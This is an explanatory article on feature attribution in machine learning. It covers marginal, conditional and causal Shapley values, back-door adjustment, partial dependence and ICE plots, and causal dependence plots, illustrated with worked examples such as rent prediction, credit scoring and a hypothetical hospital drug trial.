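# Causality-aware feature importance: conditional, interventional and causal Shapley attributions, and why they fail for macro-level features

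## Background: Shapley values and causal graphs

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by dividing the credit for it among the model's features. A feature's attribution is a number for how much it contributed to one output, relative to a reference such as the average output. For example, if a model predicts a monthly rent of 1,600 euros for a flat and its average prediction is 1,000 euros, an attribution method divides the difference of 600 euros among the floor area, the district and the model's other inputs.

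A trained model is usually written as a function f that takes inputs X = (X₁, …, X_d) and returns an output Ŷ = f(X). Lower-case letters stand for the values in a single case, so x is this flat and f(x) is its predicted rent. Y without the hat is the real outcome the model was trained to predict, here the rent that a tenant actually pays. A new lift may raise Y but leave Ŷ unchanged, because the model receives no input about lifts. The attributions discussed here concern Ŷ. Notation varies between papers. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) also uses Ŷ for the model's output, whereas *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses plain Y.

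### Removing a feature

The obvious way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove the feature and see how the output changes. Most models need a value for every feature, so removing one means choosing what to put in its place. For example, a function of floor area and district can't be evaluated on floor area alone.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features. Some set the missing input to zero, even when zero is impossible, as it is for the floor area of a flat. Others insert a default value, such as the feature's mean or a grey pixel. A few train a separate model for every subset of features, but the predictions for partial inputs then don't come from the model under study. Many average f over a range of values for the missing inputs, drawn either from their distribution given the remaining features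 (conditional removal) or from their distribution regardless of those features (marginal removal). Some image methods blur a region, but Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove anything, since a large object such as a mountain remains recognizable.

Each rule gives a value function v(S), the expected model output when only the features in the set S keep their actual values. v(S) must depend only on the kept values, a condition blurring fails, and must equal f(x) when every feature is kept. When no feature is kept, v(∅) is the reference, usually the average output. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as defining what a feature's absence means, and consider it often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based method.

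### The Shapley value

A value function does not yet settle who gets what, because a feature's contribution depends on which other features are already present. Take the rent model with two features, and suppose that some removal rule has produced these four values, in euros:

v(∅) = 1,000  v({area}) = 1,300  v({district}) = 1,100  v({area, district}) = 1,600

Starting from nothing, the area raises the expected output by 300. Once the district is in, the area raises it by 500. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which one can add the features. Two features have two orders:

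| Order | Contribution of area | Contribution of district |
|---|---|---|
| area, then district | 1,300 − 1,000 = 300 | 1,600 − 1,300 = 300 |
| district, then area | 1,600 − 1,100 = 500 | 1,100 − 1,000 = 100 |
| average | 400 | 200 |

The area gets 400 euros and the district 200, which add up to the 600-euro difference between the reference and the prediction. On its own, the area adds 300 euros and the district 100. Together they add 200 euros more than the sum of these amounts, and the Shapley value splits that 200 equally between them.

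With more features, many orders place the same set S ahead of feature i, so the average can run over sets. For n features forming the full set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the marginal contribution of i to S. For n = 2 both weights are 1/2 (0!·1!/2! and 1!·0!/2!), so the formula again gives 400 and 200. Since n features have 2ⁿ subsets, twenty features require more than a million values of v.

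Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, applies the formula to voting power. A parliament of 100 seats needs 51 votes to pass a law. One party has 35 seats and five small parties have 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass a law and 0 otherwise. If the parties enter a room in random order, the large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it comes in third or fourth, which happens in a third of all orders. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/3, and each small party's is 2/15.

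Lloyd Shapley derived this average from axioms, which are properties that a fair division ought to have. He counted three in his own paper, while Serrano lists four. The shares must add up to the total. A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. Two players who contribute the same to every coalition get equal shares. If the values of two games are added to form a third game, each player's share in the third is the sum of their shares in the first two. For example, if a model predicts rent by adding the outputs of two functions, one for basic rent and one for a heating charge, then each feature's attribution for the predicted rent is the sum of its attributions for the two parts, provided the removal rule is the same throughout.

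Only one division satisfies all four axioms. In simple cases, the axioms give the answer without a formula. In another of Serrano's parliaments, two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have one each. No coalition needs a single-seat party to win, so those three get zero. Any two of the other three parties have a majority, so they are interchangeable despite their different sizes, and each gets a third of the total.

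It is debatable how far the axioms justify the Shapley value. Serrano sees little moral content in additivity and treats it as a mathematical convenience, though H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the same formula follows without it, from efficiency (the shares add up), symmetry and the requirement that a player's share depend only on that player's marginal contributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) extended the uniqueness result to feature attribution, using three properties of its own. Its theorem holds for a given way of representing missing inputs, so the axioms alone can't justify an attribution, because they determine how to divide v but not which v to divide. They guarantee zero credit only to features that never change v, and under some removal rules a feature that f ignores can still change v and receive credit.

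### Causal graphs and interventions

An attribution can be interpreted causally only if v(S) describes what would happen to the output if somebody changed the inputs. The standard notation for such claims is the causal graph, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A is a direct cause of B, relative to the other variables in the graph. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, so it is called a directed acyclic graph.

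Each node has a structural equation, which computes the variable from its direct causes plus a random term for everything the graph leaves out. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow equals the height of the pole times a factor for the position of the sun. Sani and colleagues borrow the flagpole from the philosophy of explanation, where it illustrates an asymmetry: the height explains the shadow, but not the reverse. A structural equation has a direction, like an assignment in a computer program, because lengthening the shadow would not make the pole taller, even though the equation can be solved for the height.

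An intervention, do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. In the equations, the constant x replaces the right-hand side of the equation for X. On the graph, the intervention removes every arrow into X and leaves everything else unchanged. *Causality, mediation and time* recounts that Pearl calls this graph operation surgery. For example, pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" is an intervention on the needle. The needle's position then no longer depends on the air pressure, and moving it does not cause rain.

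A causal graph distinguishes several reasons why two variables can be associated. A common cause influences both variables. For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn, so the two rise and fall together although neither causes the other. A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect, as when rain makes the road wet and the wet road makes cars skid. The total effect of rain on skidding includes its effect through the wet road, whereas the direct effect is what would remain if the wetness of the road were held fixed. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and looking only at cases with a particular value of the collider can create an association between causes that are otherwise unrelated. For example, a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. These faults may be unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that fail to start, an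 empty tank is more likely if the battery works.

The back-door criterion turns these patterns into a rule for choosing which variables to hold constant when estimating the effect of X on Y from observations. A set of variables Z meets the criterion if it contains nothing that X influences, and if it blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. A path is blocked when Z includes a variable on it that is not a collider, or when the path contains a collider and Z includes neither that collider nor anything the collider influences. The everyday version is to compare days of the same temperature before deciding whether ice cream causes sunburn. For a set Z that qualifies, the effect follows from observed data alone:

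E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The ordinary conditional expectation E[Y | X = x] has nearly the same form, but its weights are P(Z = z | X = x). A hypothetical hospital with 200 patients shows why this difference matters. Half of the patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug mostly to them.

| Patients | Treated | Recovered with the drug | Untreated | Recovered without it |
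|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 100 mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |

Let X = 1 mean that a patient received the drug and Y = 1 that the patient recovered. Of the 100 treated patients, 58 recovered, so E[Y | X = 1] = 0.58. Of the 100 untreated patients, 72 recovered, so E[Y | X = 0] = 0.72. The drug looks harmful in this comparison because severity is a common cause of treatment and outcome. Severity meets the back-door criterion, so we can adjust for it by weighting the recovery rate in each severity group by that group's share of all patients. This gives E[Y | do(X = 1)] = ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.70 and E[Y | do(X = 0)] = ½ · 0.4 + ½ · 0.8 = 0.60. Giving the drug to everyone would therefore raise recovery by ten percentage points compared with giving it to no one. The adjustment requires causal knowledge that the table does not contain. *Causal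 attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, an ecological study, explains that moving from "observing" to "doing" takes either an experiment or a causal model of the system, and that correlations by themselves are not enough.

Observing a model's input and setting it can also lead to different expected outputs. Janzing and colleagues consider the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where each input is 0 or 1. In the data, the two inputs always agree, and both equal 1 half of the time. Whenever X₂ = 1 is observed, X₁ is also 1, so E[Ŷ | X₂ = 1] = 1. If an analyst sets X₂ to 1 and leaves X₁ alone, the output is still 1 only half of the time, so E[Ŷ | do(X₂ = 1)] = 1/2, which is the average output. X₂ is therefore perfectly associated with the output but has no effect on it. Conditional removal gives v({2}) = 1, while marginal removal gives v({2}) = 1/2.

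In the general version, all the inputs share an unobserved common cause. The output depends only on the inputs, so every path from X₁ back through the common cause to the output passes through one of the other inputs. Those inputs are observed and together satisfy the back-door criterion, so adjusting for them identifies the effect of X₁ on the output.

### Micro-level inputs and macro-level features

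In the rent example, the model's inputs are the same quantities that people talk about, but this is not true for images. A bird classifier receives a grid of pixel values. Each pixel is a micro-level input, which means a raw quantity that enters the model. An ornithologist who looks at the same photograph talks about the shape of the wing. Wing shape is a macro-level feature, which means a property that people can name and that depends on many micro-level inputs at once. The classifier has no input for it. The micro-level inputs are words or tokens for text, and successive measurements for a recording.

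Sani and colleagues give two reasons for explaining predictions at the macro level. First, a single pixel may barely affect the output even when a large group of pixels determines it. For example, changing one background pixel in a photograph of a bird typically does nothing, but replacing the whole background may change the predicted species. Second, people can more often alter macro-level features, such as the lighting or the background.

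A causal graph can represent the relations between the label, the macro-level features, the pixels and the model's output. The real label Y, here the species of the bird, influences macro-level features such as wing shape and wing pattern. These features may influence one another, and together they determine the pixels X that the camera records. The pixels alone determine the model's output Ŷ. A macro-level feature therefore affects the output only through the pixels, and it can be associated with the output without affecting it, because the species is a common cause of all these features. A list of named features, unlike a list of the model's inputs, may also omit something relevant, which introduces hidden common causes.

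### A short history

Shapley published his solution in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Game theory assumed that players could value every prospect before them, and he wanted to extend this to the prospect of playing a game. He did not intend his solution as a method of explanation.

Statisticians approached feature importance in other ways. In 2001 Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence, which tracks a model's average output as one feature varies. In the same year Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied the Shapley value to linear regression, fitting a new regression for every subset of the predictors. In 2009 Erik Štrumbelj and colleagues applied it to individual predictions, with a separate model for each subset. By 2010 a revised version of their method needed only one model and filled in the missing inputs at random. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick followed in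 2016 with Quantitative Input Influence, a framework that Janzing and colleagues say contains their own causal argument, at least implicitly.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee presented it in 2017 as a common framework for six existing methods, and released software with it. They defined the value function as the model's expected output conditional on the features kept. Conditional expectations are hard to compute, so they approximated this one by assuming that the features are independent of one another. This amounts to marginal removal, so the widely used software follows a different removal rule from the one in the theory.

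By 2019 researchers disagreed about this mismatch. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland treated the independence assumption as a flaw and developed better approximations to the conditional expectation for dependent features. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi pointed out that conditional expectations can credit features that the model never uses. In November Janzing and colleagues argued that the software was right and the theory was wrong, because the question is what happens when somebody sets the inputs. They concluded that attempts to improve SHAP by conditioning had made it worse. A year later Covert and colleagues, including both of SHAP's inventors, disagreed, arguing that conditional removal is the only rule consistent with the axioms of probability.

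Other researchers proposed using more causal structure than either rule contains. Tom Heskes and colleagues introduced causal Shapley values in 2020, which use a causal graph of the features themselves. Yonghan Jung and colleagues extended the idea in 2022 to graphs with hidden common causes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still list marginal and conditional removal as separate options, and note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent of one another.

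## Deciding which causal question to answer

Some of the disagreement over removal rules arises because researchers have different questions in mind. A small credit-scoring example separates three of them.

A lender scores loan applicants on education X₁ and income X₂, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The score is f(X₁, X₂) = 10·X₂, so the formula takes education as an input but doesn't use it. One applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.5, which gives her a score of 15, compared with a mean score of 0. The real outcome Y is whether a borrower repays the loan.

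### Three ways for education to matter

Suppose the applicant wants to know whether her education matters. She may be asking whether the output of f changes when somebody changes only that input. If a clerk overwrites her education with any other value, the score stays at 15. We can work this out from the formula alone, without knowing how people come by their education or income.

Or she may want to know how the score would change if her education changed in the world and her other features responded. With another degree she might earn more, which would raise the score. Whether that would happen depends on why education and income are correlated. If degrees lead to better-paid jobs, education affects the score even though the formula doesn't use it. But if rich parents pay for degrees and also find their children good jobs, the correlation could be 0.8 even though a degree adds nothing to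 anyone's income.

She may also be asking whether more education would make her more likely to repay. Education might help her find a new job faster in a recession, which would help her repay even though the score does not reflect it. Conversely, an inflated payslip raises the score without making her more likely to repay.

A change in a model's prediction is easily mistaken for an effect in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Entering a higher sales figure raises the predicted number of drownings, but selling more ice cream does not cause drownings. The change in the prediction matches a real effect only if the set of variables in the model meets certain conditions.

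| Task | Question | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model, or auditing which inputs it uses | What does f do when an input changes? | The model |
| Advising an applicant on how to be accepted | How does the output change when a feature changes in the world and others respond? | The model and a causal graph of the features |
| Advising an applicant on how to become a better risk, or learning about the world | What would change Y? | A causal graph that includes Y |

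König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, discuss this choice for people rejected by a model. In their example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts that they are free of Covid. Cough drops may change a visitor's symptoms and therefore the prediction, but not the infection. Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision, without accounting for how features affect one another. Causal recourse accounts for those effects but is still designed only to gain acceptance, so both methods can recommend cough drops. Their proposed method is designed to improve Y, here the visitor's actual infection status, and considers only actions on its causes, such as vaccination.

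They argue that advice should always aim to change Y, because a retrained model may stop rewarding cough drops, and a hospital that promises to keep rewarding them commits itself to misclassifying people. They allow that gaming a model may be justified if the model's task is itself morally questionable. They treat contesting a decision as a separate goal. An applicant who suspects that the lender marked her down for her education needs to know how the formula works, and advice about what she could realistically change would not help her.

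### One case or a population

All three questions can concern one case or a whole population, and the answers can be quite different. An explanation of this applicant's score has 15 points to divide. An applicant with an average income scores 0, so there is no difference to divide, even though income accounts for all the variation in scores among applicants. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* makes the same distinction between value functions. Early work on linear regression used R², the share of variance across the data that the features in S explain, whereas SHAP and similar methods use a value function tied to one instance.

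Analysts often build a population measure by pooling attributions for individuals, which can hide how features work together. Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, simulated 100,000 children from birth to age 16. The children could experience three kinds of adverse event, labelled Loss, SES and Dynamic, and twelve known rules determined health outcomes. Under one rule, a child has the outcome if the first Dynamic event comes before the first Loss event. SHAP plots pooled over all the children marked both kinds of event as influential for most models, but did not reveal that their order mattered. Plots for single children did reveal this, with the missing Dynamic events receiving negative values in a child who had a Loss event and no Dynamic event before it.

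Estimating an effect in the world also takes more knowledge for one person than for a group. König and colleagues can estimate what vaccination would do for a visitor with particular symptoms only if they know the structural equations. If they know only the causal graph, and there are no hidden common causes, they can estimate the average effect among people who share features that vaccination doesn't affect, such as a postcode. They can't narrow the group by current symptoms, because vaccination influences symptoms.

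### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to settle the dispute between marginal Shapley values, which they call interventional, and conditional ones, which they call observational. Marginal values are "true to the model" because an input that f ignores gets no credit. Conditional values are "true to the data" because they follow the correlations among the features and give credit to any feature that carries information about the output. They consider neither right in general, and they tested both on different kinds of tasks.

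"True to the Model or True to the Data?" supports marginal Shapley values with an experiment on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. It trains a logistic regression to predict default, ranks each applicant's features by marginal or conditional Shapley value, and then sets up to ten features to their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because the marginal Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and the log odds fall by exactly this amount when the feature moves to the mean. The test also changes each input separately, while a real applicant who changes jobs may alter several features at once. The result therefore supports marginal values as a description of f, but it is weak evidence that they make good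 advice.

Conditional values can help with a different kind of audit, which checks whether a model's predictions track a feature it was not given. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference in a US health survey, and left out body mass index (BMI). BMI still received conditional credit because it correlates with the inputs. If the omitted feature were race, such credit would show that the predictions track race through other inputs, though Chen and colleagues note that simple correlations can show this too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares conditional and interventional values on four prediction tasks from US census data.

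As an example of learning about the world, Chen and colleagues used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values can credit a gene that the Lasso dropped, and that gene may be a real cause. When the researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes, marginal values did about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

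This simulation was favourable to conditional values, because the response had no effects among the genes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example where a feature is an effect of Y. A doctor wants to know whether a patient has diabetes (Y = 1) but the patient has eaten breakfast before the blood test. Glucose G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, and on the disease:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

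Without breakfast (C = 0), the expected reading is 85 for a healthy patient and 125 for a diabetic one, so a reading of 135 suggests diabetes. With C = 100, the expected readings are 125 and 165, so the same reading suggests good health. For a given glucose reading, a sound prediction therefore goes down as C goes up, and high values of C receive negative conditional Shapley values. These values correctly describe the prediction, but as a statement about Y they would mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. They are negative because of conditioning on glucose, which is a collider here.

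### Reading importance scores as causes of the outcome

Many researchers nevertheless use attributions to find out what drives Y. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single case. They judged that 42.5% of the papers treated the explanations as evidence about the real outcome. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

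Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, tested this practice on two simulated datasets, each with 10,000 cases, eight predictors and linear relationships. In one, the predictors are independent and affect Y equally, and every importance measure rated them about equal. In the other, they influence one another:

- C → X ← A
- X → D → Y
- A → K → Y
- Y → H
- X → F and D → G

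The variable of interest, X, causes Y through D and has a correlation of 0.92 with Y. Vowels fitted a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network, then measured importance using the regression coefficients, the forest's built-in importance scores, and Shapley values for the forest and the network.

With all eight predictors included, X scored as unimportant on every measure. The regression and the network gave most weight to K, D and H, and the forest gave nearly all its weight to H, which is an effect of Y. When Vowels removed H, K and D scored as important in the regression and the network, while C and D did in the forest. X scored as important in the regression and the network only after Vowels also removed D.

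These scores may still describe the models correctly. Adding X to a model that has D improves its predictions little, and a forest that has H, whose correlation with Y rounds to 1.00, can predict Y with little else. But if Y were a disease, someone who read the forest's scores as causal would treat H, a symptom, and overlook X.

Vowels used only one complex graph, so the experiment can't show how often such failures happen. Wang and colleagues used 81 simulated datasets, which varied in the number of features, their correlation, and the nonlinear and interaction terms. For each dataset, they selected the best of many models and compared its explanations with the true process. They measured direction alignment, which is how often an attribution and the true outcome move the same way when one feature changes, and strength alignment, which is the rank correlation between the estimated and true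 order of importance.

Alignment was high on average, but in the worst cases SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5, as did LIME's direction alignment, for which 0.5 is no better than chance. Correlation between features lowered alignment the most. High accuracy did not prevent failures, because models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on different features. In one dataset, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. Explanations tended to be more reliable where such models agreed, so disagreement between them is a sign that an explanation may be unreliable.

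Even these averages are probably too favorable. The simulation generated Y from the features, so no feature could be an effect of Y, unlike H in Vowels's data. It also defined the true direction with all other features held fixed, which leaves out indirect effects such as X's effect through D. In a simulated dataset from *Causal SHAP* (2025), a diet score affected cardiovascular risk only indirectly. The true effect was 0.55, and six attribution methods gave values from −0.55 to 2.40.

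Coupland and colleagues found attributions with the wrong sign even in models that predicted almost perfectly. Under one of their rules, a Dynamic event before a Loss event leads to the outcome unless an SES event occurs. For one child with the outcome, a network's SHAP values were negative for every Dynamic event, although the first one helped cause the outcome. The evidence is from plots of individual children, so it does not show how common the error is.

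Wang and colleagues recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses about Y, and other methods to test them. For exploratory work, Vowels suggests causal discovery, which infers parts of a graph from data, or mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. However, mutual information finds predictors, which need not be causes. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) gives an example in which the number of people wearing shorts carries 0.56 bits of information about an ice cream shop's sales, and advertising carries 0.41. Only advertising increases sales, and the number of people wearing shorts predicts them because both depend on the weather.

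## Plotting how the output changes with one feature

A Shapley value is a single number, so it doesn't show what the output would be if the feature took another value. A plot of the model's output against the feature can show this over the feature's whole range. Whoever draws one has to decide what happens to the other features as the plotted one changes. The most common plots hold them fixed, while causal dependence plots can let them change in response.

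### Partial dependence and ICE curves

To draw the partial dependence of predicted rent on floor area, an analyst takes data on N flats and a grid of areas, such as 30, 40 and 50 square metres. She overwrites the area of every flat with 30, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model on all N flats and averages the outputs. The average is the height of the curve at 30, and she repeats the procedure for the rest of the grid. For feature j, with X₋ⱼ standing for all the other features and x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ for their values in case i, the formula is

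PDⱼ(x) = E[f(x, X₋ⱼ)] ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ f(x, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)

At a case's actual value xⱼ, the partial dependence equals v({j}) under marginal removal. Friedman, who introduced the plot, also considered averaging over the distribution of the other features given the plotted feature's value, but decided against it because the curve would partly reflect associations among the features. In the credit-scoring example, where f = 10·X₂ and education and income have a correlation of 0.8, the partial dependence of the score on education is flat. The conditional average rises by 8 points per unit of education if the two features are linearly related.

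If the model adds a function of the plotted feature to a function of the others, the partial dependence curve has exactly the shape of the first function. If the model multiplies the two functions, the curve matches the first function up to a constant factor. For other models, the average may hide large differences between individual cases, so Friedman suggested checking it against the curves for a few cases chosen at random.

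Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, developed this check into the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which has one curve for every case:

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)

The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. An ICE curve holds the other features fixed at their values in case i. Despite the words "conditional expectation" in its name, it does not follow the values those features usually have when feature j equals x. The curve for a five-room flat therefore extends down to 30 square metres, although the training data may contain no such flat. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) concludes that how much of a model an explanation can convey depends less on the choice of method than on how far the inputs are from independent.

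Goldstein and colleagues show what averaging can hide with 1,000 simulated cases from the equation

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

The three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the term 1[X₃ ≥ 0] equals 1 when X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a model has learned this equation exactly, apart from the noise. The ICE curves for X₂ then come in two groups:

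| Cases | ICE curve for X₂ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| X₃ below 0 (half) | 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ | −5 |
| X₃ at least 0 (half) | 0.2x₁ + 5x₂ | +5 |

X₁ averages zero, so the partial dependence at x₂ is ½(−5x₂) + ½(5x₂) = 0. The average curve is flat, although moving X₂ across its range changes every output by 10. The average curve for X₃ is also flat, because crossing zero raises the output when X₂ is positive and lowers it when X₂ is negative. Only X₁ has a sloping average curve, and X₁ can change the output by at most 0.4. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a boosted-tree model to the simulated data and found the same pattern for X₂, with a nearly flat average curve and individual curves that rose or fell roughly in straight lines.

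ICE curves that start at different heights are hard to compare. The centred version subtracts from each curve its own value at a reference point x*, often the feature's minimum:

centred ICEᵢ(x) = ICEᵢ(x) − ICEᵢ(x*)

With x* = −1, all the curves for X₂ start at zero and spread out to +10 or −10. The derivative version plots the slope of each curve. If the plotted feature doesn't interact with the others, all the slope curves coincide. In the example, the slope curves for X₂ are two horizontal lines, at −5 and +5. For X₃, the fitted model's slopes differed only where X₃ was between about −0.025 and 0.025, so the interaction is located near the threshold of zero.

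Hundreds of crossing curves can be hard to read, which *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the "spaghetti plot" problem. Colouring the curves by a second feature helps. Goldstein and colleagues did this for 156 patients from a depression trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average curve was flat, so the two treatments looked equally good. But for individual patients, switching treatment changed the predicted score on a standard depression symptom scale by up to 3 points in either direction. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

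Goldstein and colleagues offered ICE as a tool for visualising a fitted model. They consider whether the patterns also exist in the process that produced the data only in a test for interactions, where a viewer tries to tell the real plot from 19 others made from simulated data without the interaction. Their one remark about counterfactuals is that, in a clinical setting, changing the treatment input shows how the same patient might have responded to the other treatment. A trial suits this reading because patients' circumstances usually don't determine which treatment they get. The other 37 features were demographic or concerned medical history, so the treatment could hardly have affected them. However, the model explained only about 40% of the variance, even in its training data.

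### Reading a curve as an effect on the real outcome

Zhao and Hastie (2019) later noticed, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, with the model's output in place of the expected value of Y. For example, suppose a model has learned the recovery rates by treatment and severity in the hypothetical hospital from the background section. Averaging its predictions over all patients gives a partial dependence of 0.70 with the drug and 0.60 without it, the same as the expected recovery under do(X = 1) and do(X = 0).

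A curve shows the effect on Y in this way only if the model is close to the real process, the other features block every back-door path, and the plotted feature does not affect any feature the plot holds fixed. Zhao and Hastie treat the last two conditions as one, since both belong to the back-door criterion, and also require a suitable plotting tool.

A model that predicts fairly well may still get the curve wrong. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model on data about 398 cars and plotted predicted fuel economy against acceleration. All three showed a small effect, but its direction was not the same in every model. In *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Dassen simulated data from five small causal graphs, trained random forests on the data, and compared partial dependence with the true result of setting the feature X. In the three graphs that met the back-door criterion, the curves were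 mostly close to the truth. They were less reliable in small samples and near the ends of X's range, where data can be sparse.

If the hospital's model has no input for severity, the back-door path through severity stays open, and the partial dependence plot makes the helpful drug look harmful, just as the raw recovery rates did. The plot can also mislead when the outcome causes the feature. Dassen gives the example of a model that predicts temperature from ice cream consumption, whose curve rises even though eating ice cream doesn't warm the air.

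Adding inputs doesn't always help, because a partial dependence plot adjusts for all of them, including colliders. In one of Zhao and Hastie's graphs, X₄ is a common cause of X₁ and Y, so an analyst has to adjust for it. But X₄ is a collider on another path, X₁ ← X₃ → X₄ ← X₅ → Y, and adjusting for X₄ alone opens that path. Including X₃ or X₅ in the model as well blocks it.

Zhao and Hastie plotted how predicted house prices in 506 areas around Boston varied with air pollution. The predicted price hardly changed until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then it dropped. To interpret the drop as an effect of pollution, they had to assume that pollution influences none of the other features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that those other features block every back-door path. They left open whether the drop was causal or came from a hidden common cause.

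Holding a mediator fixed removes the part of a feature's effect that runs through it. In the same Boston data, house prices tend to rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but the ICE curves fall, mainly at short distances. Zhao and Hastie suggest that areas near the centre may have more crime, which lowers prices. The curves hold crime fixed, so they describe how much more buyers would pay to live close to work if the areas were otherwise alike. This direct effect may be interesting in itself, but somebody who wants the total effect of distance would get the wrong sign. Zhao and Hastie also consider the name "individual conditional expectation" potentially misleading when the plotted feature affects other features.

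Dassen simulated the extreme case, in which X affects Y only through Z:

Z = X + noise  Y = Z + noise

Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 on average. A model that has exactly learned the second equation ignores X, so its partial dependence on X is flat. The random forests' curves were much flatter than the true curve, and sloped downwards in four of the nine combinations of noise level and sample size. Adjusting for a variable that the plotted feature affects can also open a spurious path, as *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) warns.

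These conditions are easier to meet for Ŷ than for Y. Zhao (2024), in the talk *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…”*, points out that hidden common causes don't matter if we only want to know what f does when someone sets one input and leaves the rest alone. In practice, the warnings about Y are still needed. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends plotting ICE curves alongside partial dependence and warns against using partial dependence to answer causal questions.

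### Causal dependence plots

An applicant who wonders what another degree would do to her credit score needs a curve for Ŷ that includes the resulting change in her income. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, propose drawing it with an explanatory causal model. This consists of structural equations for the features, with f added as the equation for Ŷ. It doesn't need an equation for Y. For each case and each value on the grid, the procedure has three steps:

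1. Infer the random terms in the equations from the case's observed features.
2. Set the plotted feature to the grid value and recompute every feature it affects, keeping the random terms the same.
3. Enter the resulting features into the model and record the output.

Joining the outputs gives one curve per case, and the average of these curves is the total dependence. For the natural direct dependence, the analyst resets every feature that changed in step 2, except the plotted one, to its observed value before running the model.

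The main example of Loftus and colleagues has parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S. P is uniform between 0 and 1.5, and the noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.2:

F = 2P³ + noise  S = F − P² + noise

Moving P from 0 to 1 raises F by 2 and P² by 1, so S rises by 1. If F stays fixed, S falls by 1. Suppose a model has learned f(P, F) = F − P², and we plot its predictions for a case with P = 1 and F = 2.1. The equation for F gives 2 when P = 1, so the random term in this case is 0.1.

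| Plot | Funding at P = 0 | Prediction at P = 0 | Funding at P = 1 | Prediction at P = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total dependence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | +1 |
| Natural direct dependence | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | −1 |

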